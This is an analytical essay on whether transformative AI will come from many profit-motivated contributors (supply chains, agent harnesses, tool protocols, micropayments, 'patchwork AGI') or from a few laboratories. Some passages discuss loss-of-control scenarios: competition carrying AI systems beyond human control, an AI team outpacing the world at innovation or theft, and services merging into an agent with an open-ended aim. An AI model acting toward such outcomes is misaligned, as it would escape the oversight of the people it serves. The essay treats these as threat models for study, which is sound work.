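# Transformative AI without a designer: capability that grows from many profit-motivated contributors

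## What it means for AI to have no designer

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing on its safety is about a single system that one laboratory trains, tests and then releases. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most methods for making AI behave well are designed for such a system. But AI could also become transformative without any firm setting out to make it so, as thousands of firms each add something that somebody will pay for, such as a faster chip, a model that answers tax questions, or a program that lets other programs book a hotel.

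The AI ecosystem as a whole has no designer, although somebody designs each part. It consists of the chips, clouds, models, tools, protocols, applications and users that depend on one another and belong to many owners. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains the underlying language model, and the app's developer adapts it using data from two unrelated hospitals. That makes four contributors, not counting whoever supplies the computing power, and the developer may know little about what went into the original model.

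### No single builder, no plan, no brake

"No designer" can mean that AI has no single builder, that it follows no overall plan, or that no party could stop it. People often conflate these claims, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

AI has no single builder. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations in them. Starting from 36 large model developers, they found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after excluding those that rarely appear. Their search favours English-language sources and firms close to the big developers, and it misses private deals, so the real number is presumably higher.

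An airliner contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, but one manufacturer draws up the design, tests the finished aircraft and answers to a regulator for it. No company has that role in the AI ecosystem. Cen and colleagues describe the supply chain as arising "organically", because firms that specialise in one piece of the work do it more efficiently. Similarly, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that markets in which AI agents (models set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools) trade with one another will emerge by accident, as a by-product of adoption, unless somebody changes course. They add that perhaps no party will be able to see the state of the whole, since the agents answer to different owners.

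No one seems to test the whole system, either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. For the others, a buyer can find at best an evaluation of the underlying model. Some developers may test more than they publish. But it is hard to see who could fully test the agents that businesses assemble with a product like HubSpot's Breeze, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model.

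The claim that no party could stop this growth is much weaker, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a plan. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so three companies could halt a large share of them by cutting off access. Ownership can also become more concentrated. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that the chip designer had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the site where developers share more than 3 million models, and promised to keep it open to all. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and people who have downloaded them keep their copies even if the company withdraws the model.

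### The layers from chip to user

NVIDIA and AMD design the chips at the bottom of the supply chain, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies manufacturing machines. All four companies earn their money from hardware. NVIDIA's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy chips in bulk and rent out computing time. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists security and help with putting models into operation among the related services they sell.

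*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function that takes in a context, such as text or an image, and produces an output. A base model is a large model that others build on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral make base models, and firms such as Scale AI and Mercor earn fees for supplying and labelling the training data. A laboratory can sell the use of its model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. The customer's program sends a request over the internet and receives the model's reply, and the customer pays according to use. A developer that gives away its model's weights has to earn money another way.

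Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production and gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. The base-model provider supplies the model and computing power, and charges for the computing. The downstream firm brings data and expertise, then sells the adapted model to its customers as an online service.

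A model on its own answers once and stops. To turn it into an agent, somebody has to write a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a working procedure. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts this as an equation, agent = model + harness, while *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. The core of a harness is a loop in which the model proposes a step, and the harness carries it out, for example by running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the result back to the model. The loop repeats until a check finds the task complete or a limit ends the run. Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, from a general goal without step-by-step instructions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known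 harnesses, and their makers charge for subscriptions or usage. The developers of seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish the harness or framework as open source.

The tools often belong to yet another party. A tool server is a program that offers agents an outside function, such as search or payments, through a shared protocol. A protocol is an agreed message format that lets two programs work together even if their authors have never met. The dominant one for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which 20 of the 30 agents support. Small changes to a protocol can matter commercially. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* explains that the July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in each message's header, so an intermediary can count and route calls without opening them. According to Doerrfeld (2026), in *4 MCP Monetization Models for Agentic Commerce*, a tool server's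 owner can charge for the underlying API, include the server in a more expensive subscription, charge per call or bill for a finished result.

A router sends each piece of work to a model, typically a cheap one for easy pieces and an expensive one for hard ones. Some routers are just a few rules inside the harness. Operators of independent routers usually make money from a fee or a margin on the traffic.

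The application that a person opens, such as the doctor's app, comes last. Its maker charges the clinic, pays the suppliers below and keeps what is left. Users contribute too, since developers often use data from them to improve later models.

The real arrangement is messier than this list because some companies fill several roles. Google sells computing time, trains models and runs applications. ByteDance trains its own models and, according to Cen and colleagues, also uses OpenAI's through a Microsoft licence. The contributions also blend together. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to soup rather than Lego, because it is hard to tell which ingredient of a fine-tuned model caused which behaviour. If the base-model provider changes its model, applications built on it may break, and their developers may have no way to reverse the effect.

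### How one addition leads to the next

These layers can grow without anyone coordinating them. Suppose a bookkeeping firm with four employees handles invoices for builders. The invoices arrive as scans of crumpled paper, and the general-purpose models the firm has tried keep confusing the order number with the amount due. This leaves a small unmet demand, so the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on ten years of its own corrected invoices, and most of the errors go away.

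It then puts the invoice reader on a tool server and charges other people's agents one cent a page. Card networks and processors commonly take a fixed fee of about 30 cents per payment, as *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains, which rules out a price of one cent. A newer protocol, x402, makes such small payments possible. The server answers a request with "payment required" and its terms, the agent signs an authorisation, and an intermediary transfers the money in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. *Charge for MCP tools*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows developers how to price a tool by replacing one function in their code.

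Strangers now reuse the invoice-reading tool. An agent that processes travel expenses for a company abroad finds it in a catalogue and pays for forty pages, and nobody at either firm knows that the other exists. The agent may not even need an account: Foroudian (2026), in *Composio Instant pay-per-use tools for agents*, describes a broker that gives agents one wallet for more than 100 paid tools. Reuse also makes the next addition cheaper, because a developer who wants to sell automatic sales-tax refunds can buy the invoice reading and write only the refund part. Once refunds are cheap, small traders who never bothered to claim them start asking for the service. Some of them have receipts in languages that the invoice reader handles badly, which creates a new demand that somebody else can make money by meeting. Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar effect at the level of base models,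 which spared businesses the cost of training a powerful model from scratch and so drew many more of them into AI.

So far, strangers' programs do not often make tiny payments to each other. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, between September 2025 and June 2026. A catalogue of 25,163 paid listings contained only 811 distinct recipients, because two mass producers had generated over three quarters of the entries. Of those 811, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. About 85% of the 136.7 million payments were circular or stayed inside a cluster of linked accounts. The independent trade was worth somewhere between $188,000 and $20 million, which is low even at the upper end.

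That is a poor result for the one-cent version of the loop. It is weaker evidence about the loop in general, since firms also buy tools through ordinary subscriptions and contracts, without a blockchain. The payment technology is also new. In July 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, introduced a service that lets sellers charge agents for any web page, dataset or tool. A few firms have since begun to use it, and Cloudflare is taking applications from other American sellers for a closed trial.

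### When every part behaves and the whole does not

Component alignment means that each model or agent behaves as its developer and user intend. System alignment means that the combined effect of all the components serves people's interests. An invoice reader has component alignment if it reads invoices accurately and keeps them private, but that does not establish whether ten thousand such tools together leave people better off.

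Overfishing shows how owners can all get the obedience they want and still end up worse off. Suppose twenty boats share a bay, and each skipper does exactly what the boat's owner asks and breaks no law. Each extra tonne a boat lands this year reduces the fleet's later catch by two tonnes, because those fish would have bred. That boat bears only a twentieth of the loss, or 0.1 tonnes, so its owner comes out 0.9 tonnes ahead. But when all twenty boats land an extra tonne, each gains one tonne and later loses two.

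A properly aligned skipper might think of the bay and hold back, but a skipper who does so alone gives up a tonne now to save the owner a tenth of a tonne later, and the owner may well hire someone else. With a catch limit and an inspector on the quay, though, the bay can survive a few greedy skippers.

Something similar has happened with software. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices suddenly collapsed, usually explained as the result of automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could step in. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, treats the crash as a warning for economies of AI agents. The evidence from today's AI agents is thinner. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states that "Alignment does not compose", but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites for this began by establishing that the individual agents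 were perfectly aligned. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports troubling collective dynamics among agents that nobody had trained to dominate or to capture attention. This is suggestive, though agents without that training can still be misaligned in other ways. The fishing argument shows that aligned parts can add up to a bad whole, but not how often this happens.

There is also some disagreement about what alignment should achieve. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes that system-level alignment should make agents behave as "the human modellers" prefer, which is narrower than serving people's interests. Twenty boat owners who formed a cartel might be pleased with the result, for example, but everyone who buys fish would pay more.

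### Four positions

One camp expects general capability to come from many contributors, perhaps as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do the range of mental tasks people routinely do, although no single agent can. Another expects a few laboratories to build that capability, with everyone else supplying add-ons. A more pessimistic view is that competition alone could carry the system out of human control, whoever builds it and whatever they intend. Opponents of that view think competition under good rules can keep the system aligned, much as catch limits can keep a bay from being overfished. Some of these views are compatible, and a person could believe both that a few laboratories will build the capability and that competition between them is the danger. The underlying disagreements are about whether capability comes from the model or from what people build around it,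 how decentralised the ecosystem is, and whether commercial pressure makes AI systems less honest or less safe. The answers affect who is responsible when a harm has many contributors, and where anyone could still intervene.

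## The case that general capability will come from many contributors

The position starts from an argument about economies that is older than the field of AI. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of its resources when no one person knows what they all are. He allowed that a committee of experts might master the relevant science. But much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge gets lost when officials compile statistics, because they have to lump together things whose differences matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions about resources to the "man on the spot".

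That person still needs some idea of how a local choice fits in with everyone else's, and can get it from prices. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Its price goes up, and tens of thousands of people use less of it or switch to a substitute, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek thought people would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he didn't expect them to adjust perfectly.

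The bookkeeping firm with the invoice reader is much like Hayek's man on the spot. It knows where general-purpose models go wrong on builders' invoices, a problem that large laboratories are unlikely to look for. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* makes the connection to Hayek directly, treating patchwork AGI as another case of markets outperforming planners.

But Hayek's argument is about who can make good decisions with local knowledge, and it doesn't follow that local people must also build the intelligence. One laboratory can supply copies of a general model to a million firms, and each copy can use local knowledge, such as the firm's invoices, from its first day. So the argument better supports the idea that many people will adapt and direct AI than the idea that many people will create the underlying ability.

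### Many small innovations or one big one

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky worked at an institute that then hoped to build a self-improving AI. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which improves its own tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would need something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, and he thought AI could be that.

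Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a later description of a scenario that Hanson doubts, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture. That quickly leads to several related innovations, and soon the team and its AI are better at innovation, or at theft, than everyone else put together. Hanson thought technology rarely develops like this. Most progress consists of many small improvements, which developers copy or buy from one another, so the whole economy speeds up together. He also expected sharing to get easier with time, because a new technology usually starts out in many incompatible versions and then settles on one.

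Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. Systems with different architectures would represent the world differently, and even two copies of one design would in effect develop different languages if they learned separately. An AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI that worked differently. So the gains would stay and compound within the AI that made them. Yudkowsky also expected better algorithms to matter more than bigger computers.

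Hanson's forecast about sharing looks good, though people still argue about whether he or Yudkowsky was more accurate overall. Most developers settled on one type of neural network, the transformer, so a technique that works in one laboratory will usually work in another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithms have improved roughly threefold a year over the last decade, largely through incremental changes that add up. Computing power also turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky expected.

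Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to enter the world's facts into a database by hand, but Yudkowsky was right to dismiss it. Networks that learn from huge amounts of text now far outperform it, which counts against the view that general capability will arrive in pieces. Small innovations don't require many owners either, since a single laboratory can make hundreds of them and keep them all.

### Drexler's services

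*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how developers produce AI, whereas most early writing about superintelligence imagined a mind with goals of its own. Drexler called the resulting model "comprehensive AI services". Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results on some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about science, history and engineering, but its job would still end once it had translated the text.

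To make an AI service, researchers choose a problem, decide which kinds of solution to search, write down an objective and run an optimisation method until they have a system that does the task. Each of these steps is also a task, so developers can automate it too. Better research tools then produce better AI components, some of which go into the next research tools. AI could improve faster and faster in this way without any system rewriting itself.

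Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services can fill its own gaps, because making new services is also a service. Suppose a shipping company needs to check customs forms in Portuguese and no service on the market can do it. The company asks a service-making service, which either trains a new system or joins a translator to an existing form checker. The collection as a whole can therefore take on any task, so it is generally intelligent even if none of its parts is. It can supply agents as one kind of product, but progress doesn't depend on them.

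Drexler thought a collection of AI services would be safer than a single general agent. A translation service doesn't need money or influence once the text is finished, and engineers can monitor what passes between services even if they can't interpret what happens inside them. But he also warned that the same services could help bad actors, produce addictive applications or make it easier to build dangerous agents.

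The model describes how the parts of AI fit together but doesn't specify who owns them, so one company could in principle run every service. It supports the case for many contributors only when combined with something like Hayek's argument, which gives a reason to expect that different firms will spot different gaps.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, broadly accepted that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. Ngo's doubts were about what would happen later. Powerful services would each be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

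Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique of Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a lot of background knowledge. It isn't clear how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. People also use mostly the same mental faculties for every task. If a thousand services need roughly the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

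Ngo also pointed out that something has to choose and combine the services. It would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the general agent Drexler hoped to do without. Commercial pressure could also produce such an agent. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and its services may merge into a system with an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

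Shah objected mainly because, in computer vision and language, a single network that learned the whole task from input to output had beaten systems that people designed in parts. Shah therefore expected a single general agent to outperform AI services at most tasks once somebody could build one, but expected the services to come first because structured systems tend to need less computing power. In the comments on Shah's post, Wei Dai asked why anybody would wait, since a developer could use AI services to design a general agent as soon as the services were good enough.

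Language models later confirmed much of these objections. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged having imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas one general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that general agents would be more complicated to build, and considered it likely that people would build them. But Drexler kept the rest of the account. Companies still fine-tune general models and give them detailed instructions for particular jobs, which makes them cheaper and more reliable, and Drexler expected the best applications to use several models. That leaves room for many suppliers of services, although they may all depend on a few suppliers of models.

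### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought these ideas together in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They propose that a network of agents may reach general intelligence before any single agent does. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, had made a similar suggestion a few months earlier. One of its examples was AlphaStar, a set of DeepMind agents that mastered the video game StarCraft II, though one laboratory designed and trained all of them. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly interested in a network that nobody planned, since the developers of a planned one could at least build in safeguards.

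They give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the job and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then summarises the results. None of the four agents here could have produced the report alone.

Different harnesses can give agents different strengths. A developer who writes a harness for company filings will include some accounting knowledge and make the model follow an analyst's steps. The model then does better on filings, but perhaps worse on everything else. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that the usual objections to specialisation are about human labour, and that they become reasons for it when machines do the work.

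Something then has to match jobs to agents. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes a router that stores an analysis of what each model is good at, sorts each request into a category and picks a model by weighing quality against cost. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts. Tomašev and colleagues think a better orchestrator could bring about patchwork AGI quite suddenly if the necessary skills already existed but nobody had combined them well. They think patchwork AGI could also emerge without a central orchestrator, as agents find one another in catalogues and buy the skills they lack.

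All this depends on shared protocols, such as MCP for tools and the newer Agent2Agent for messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards could increase general capability as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

Standards lower transaction costs, which here means the trouble and expense of finding an agent, connecting it to one's own systems and checking its work. If these costs stay high, the network of agents will stay sparse and general intelligence will come later, if at all. If they fall close to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone can put safety measures in place. Tomašev and colleagues expect some delay in either case. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first had to spend money on reorganising, and their measured productivity dipped before it rose. The modest trade in x402 payments suggests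 that the open part of the agent network is still sparse.

Tomašev and colleagues would still call a system patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents hired people for narrow expert tasks or physical work, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated everything. Without that condition, almost any AI system would count as generally capable, because people could do the hard parts.

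It could be hard to tell when such a network had become generally intelligent, because there would be no single product to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks in a wide enough range of fields that no member could solve alone. Researchers could track the most complex tasks that groups of agents complete, and how quickly new collaborations lead to new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate, and watch for stable clusters with heavy traffic. Since the change may be gradual, researchers might learn more from following trends than from checking whether a network has crossed a threshold.

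These criteria would be hard to apply. A researcher would have to show that no member could do the task alone with the same tools and computing power, and would need records of who communicates with whom, which belong to many companies.

The hypothesis also relied on a 2025 assessment of single agents. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model came close to the full range of human cognitive skills, and that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. Genewein and colleagues list more recent runs in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A single agent with a search tool and the ability to run code can now do every step of the financial report. The case for a patchwork therefore now depends more on the cost of using a single agent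 than on the limits of its abilities.

### When the cheaper specialist wins

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, and AGI becomes a "state of affairs" in an economy where people mainly direct and verify the work. Krier, a co-author, gives related reasons in some self-described "half-baked thoughts": models cost money to run and can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and most innovations have come from organisations and markets rather than a lone genius. Krier also expects most of AI's value to come from products, which adapt a model's raw ability to a group of users' needs, but adds that smarter agents are still better.

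A calculation with made-up numbers shows when the cost argument works. Suppose a specialist charges $1 per job and succeeds 90% of the time, while a generalist charges $10 and succeeds 95% of the time. If a failure costs the buyer F dollars, the expected cost of a job is 1 + 0.10F with the specialist and 10 + 0.05F with the generalist. The two costs are equal when 0.05F = 9, so the specialist has the lower expected cost unless a failure costs $180 or more.

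Correcting a misfiled receipt might take a few dollars' worth of somebody's time, so the specialist is easily the better choice for that work. A wrong dose of medicine or a missed clause in a contract can cost thousands of dollars or far more, which makes the extra $9 worth paying. High-stakes work will therefore tend to go to the most reliable system available. That could be a specialist in some fields, but if it is usually the strongest general model, the most consequential decisions will depend on a few laboratories even in a market full of cheap alternatives.

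The buyer can do better by using both. Suppose the buyer can easily tell when the specialist has failed and passes only those jobs to the generalist. The average job then costs 1 + 0.10 × 10 = $2. Even if the specialist fails at every job the generalist fails at, only 5% of jobs end in failure, the same as with the generalist alone, at a fifth of the price. This is probably the best economic argument for a mixture of models, and it applies to high-stakes work too, provided the buyer can spot failures in time. That can be easier in software, where an automatic test may reveal a bug within seconds, than in medicine, where a mistaken diagnosis can go unnoticed for years.

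Transaction costs reduce the specialist's advantage. If finding, connecting and supervising the specialist adds $5 per job, the break-even point in the original comparison falls from $180 to $80, and if it adds $9, the specialist has no advantage.

Falling prices can also weaken it. Tomašev and colleagues note that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper, but the buyer cares about the difference in dollars. If both prices fall by 90%, to 10 cents and $1, the specialist still costs a tenth as much, but the break-even point is only $18. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023. If specialists and generalists get cheaper at the same rate, buyers should use the generalist for a growing share of their work. The newest frontier models may stay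 expensive, though, which would preserve the difference in price.

Errors also accumulate over long jobs. Suppose the financial report has five steps that must all succeed, and that failures are independent. A chain of specialists then gets the report right 59% of the time, and the generalist 77%. At the original prices, the specialists save $45, but the generalist is worth the money once a bad report costs more than about $245, which is not much for a document that guides investments.

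*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that a laboratory will need outside capital, supply chains and customers to reach AGI. This seems right, but investors and customers can pay for a capability without contributing to its design.

### If single agents become generally capable

Even if every agent could do whatever a typical professional can, and general intelligence no longer required a patchwork of agents, a group might still be able to do more than any of its members. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. A research institute can solve problems that would defeat any single polymath, and fully automated companies might do the same at a higher level. They would also have advantages over human organisations, because agents can exchange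 information very quickly. An AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues think such groups could either trade in markets or be directed centrally, and leave open which would happen where.

Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from combining different skills. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in today's AI collectives is "often superficial". Developers typically give different instructions to several copies of one general model, and the gain often comes only from running them in parallel. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity while also farming or hunting for food. But an operator who needs more of an AI agent's time can start another copy, so agents may have less reason to specialise than people do.

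Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that real variety among agents would still help with discovery. One of their examples is the cause of peptic ulcers. Early studies pointed to excess stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, so research on bacteria nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued it and eventually showed that bacteria were responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite Hong and Page's mathematical result that a varied group should outperform a group of experts on sufficiently difficult problems, because its members get stuck in different places. They conclude that diverse teams of agents are more likely to make deep breakthroughs than a single superintelligent agent.

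They admit that current multi-agent systems fall short of this. Nearly all the prominent agents run on models from three companies, and agents that share a model presumably tend to get stuck in the same places. If variety matters as much as Singer and Garzino Demo think, that is a reason to want many independent model developers, but it is little evidence that there will be many.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (March 2026) go further and treat all intelligence as social. On their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of pooling what individuals knew, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't need to understand what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which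 can split into copies, divide up a task and combine the results.

The most direct evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem at length before answering, produce something like a debate in which several voices question and correct one another. When the researchers amplified this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models also developed more of it when their trainers rewarded them only for correct answers. A clash of perspectives therefore seems to improve reasoning, but the perspectives can all come from one developer's model. If that works well enough, a laboratory may be able to produce its own team of experts and have little need for outside contributors.

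## The case that a few laboratories will build it

The opposing view is that a few laboratories create general capability and the other contributors distribute it. If an app that summarises visits to the doctor disappeared, another developer could build a similar one on the same language model, but no app developer could replace the model if every model of that quality disappeared. People who hold this view accept that thousands of firms take part, but they think hardly any of those firms affect how capable AI is.

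### Why a general model might not need to trade

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, responds to Krier's remarks about products and markets. Its main premise is that one can rank AI models on nearly a single scale. A lawyer and a doctor may know nothing of each other's fields, so each has something to sell the other. But the leading laboratories' general models are the best at almost every task AI does well, with minor exceptions such as the board game Go.

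The essay attributes this to how laboratories train their models. They train on more or less the whole internet and quickly copy one another's improvements. Since a large model gets better at many things at once, it makes little sense to use the same computing power to train many narrow ones. This argument applies the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Firms occasionally announce a specialised system that beats the frontier models at diagnosis or legal reasoning, but the next general model overtakes it a few months later. The essay replies to Krier that an AI can also learn to design products.

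The essay's next question is why such AIs would remain separate enough to trade. People need markets partly because they can't copy each other's knowledge, and because one person can't work on a legal case and treat patients at the same time. An AI could pass on a skill by copying the relevant parameters. A unified AI wouldn't need prices to share information among its parts, or contracts to make them cooperate.

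The ranking has some support. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. That number would mean little if models that were good at mathematics tended to be bad at programming. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) stress in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that frontier models are "jagged", meaning that they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. This doesn't refute the ranking, because the models may all fail in much the same places, but it means that a person or a narrower tool has to fill the gaps.

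Claude, for example, can design proteins that attach to a chosen target, but it still relies on specialised open-source models, which it directs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing from an outside company. But a general model inside Anthropic made more than 30 of these specialised models run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. Specialised models may therefore remain useful as tools while a laboratory takes over more of the work of improving them.

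The best model is also not always the best buy, as the earlier comparison of a $1 specialist with a $10 generalist showed. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. A laboratory can run another copy of its model instead of hiring help, but the copy needs chips, and while chips are scarce the same reasoning applies.

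Some readers of the essay objected that a model needs a lot of knowledge about a particular job, including what is in a company's private documents, so each copy becomes a kind of specialist. The reply was that the amount of such knowledge is usually small, since most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and part of what they learn is general to the profession, which the AI would already know. That seems fair for skills but less so for secrets, since a company may refuse to share even short records. Another reader pointed out, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008, that copies which keep learning after release might become too different to exchange skills easily.

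### When local knowledge can travel

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can weaken Hayek's case for local decisions in two ways. It can turn knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads into data that others can use, for example by learning from recordings of how experts work. It can also process far more of that data than a human manager could.

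Their model is about who should own the assets of a business, such as the shops and ovens of a café chain. Each café manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and a contract can't fully specify that effort. A manager who owns the café has a stronger reason to make the effort than one who owns nothing, because an owner could carry on alone if negotiations with headquarters broke down. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés better if it owns them all.

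Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the gain from coordination, meaning the factor by which it multiplies the return on a manager's effort. They write α for the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could still get without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the return on effort by more than 60%.

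Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters can buy the ovens but can't use them well without the manager. Central ownership would weaken the manager's incentive without any gain, so the manager should own the café. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the ovens, and the condition above applies again.

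Headquarters might still be unable to keep track of every café. If it can process only K of the N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 20, coordination has to multiply the return on effort by about six before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. In either case, central ownership can also win with a smaller factor.

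Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' market share has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before modern AI, though, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends don't necessarily predict what more powerful AI will do.

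They also give conditions under which decisions would remain decentralised:

- Some knowledge may resist being turned into data. A person may read a customer's expression better than a machine, or recognise a disease so rare that there are few records to learn from.
- Distance causes delay. A Mars rover has to act for itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive.
- Contracts can't cover every contingency, even between machines, so a local agent may need the authority to deal with surprises.
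- Competition law, privacy rules or professional licensing may prevent centralisation, and people may simply want a human judge or therapist.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although local control might do better during a turbulent transition.

This argument concerns who controls decisions, not who trains the models. A café chain could run its cafés centrally with a model it rents from another company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the effect can also go the other way, when knowledge moves from headquarters to local managers. An independent café might buy pricing advice that only a chain could once afford. Knowledge that can be transferred also still has an owner. The bookkeeping firm's ten years of corrected invoices are already data, but the firm may not want to sell them to a laboratory that could then compete with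 it. The argument removes one reason to expect many contributors, but it doesn't show that a few laboratories will do everything.

### Ten thousand agents, one owner

Several large teams of agents in 2026 belonged to a single laboratory, whereas patchwork AGI is usually pictured as agents from many owners working together. In February, Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) described 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete proof of that theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that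 a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result.

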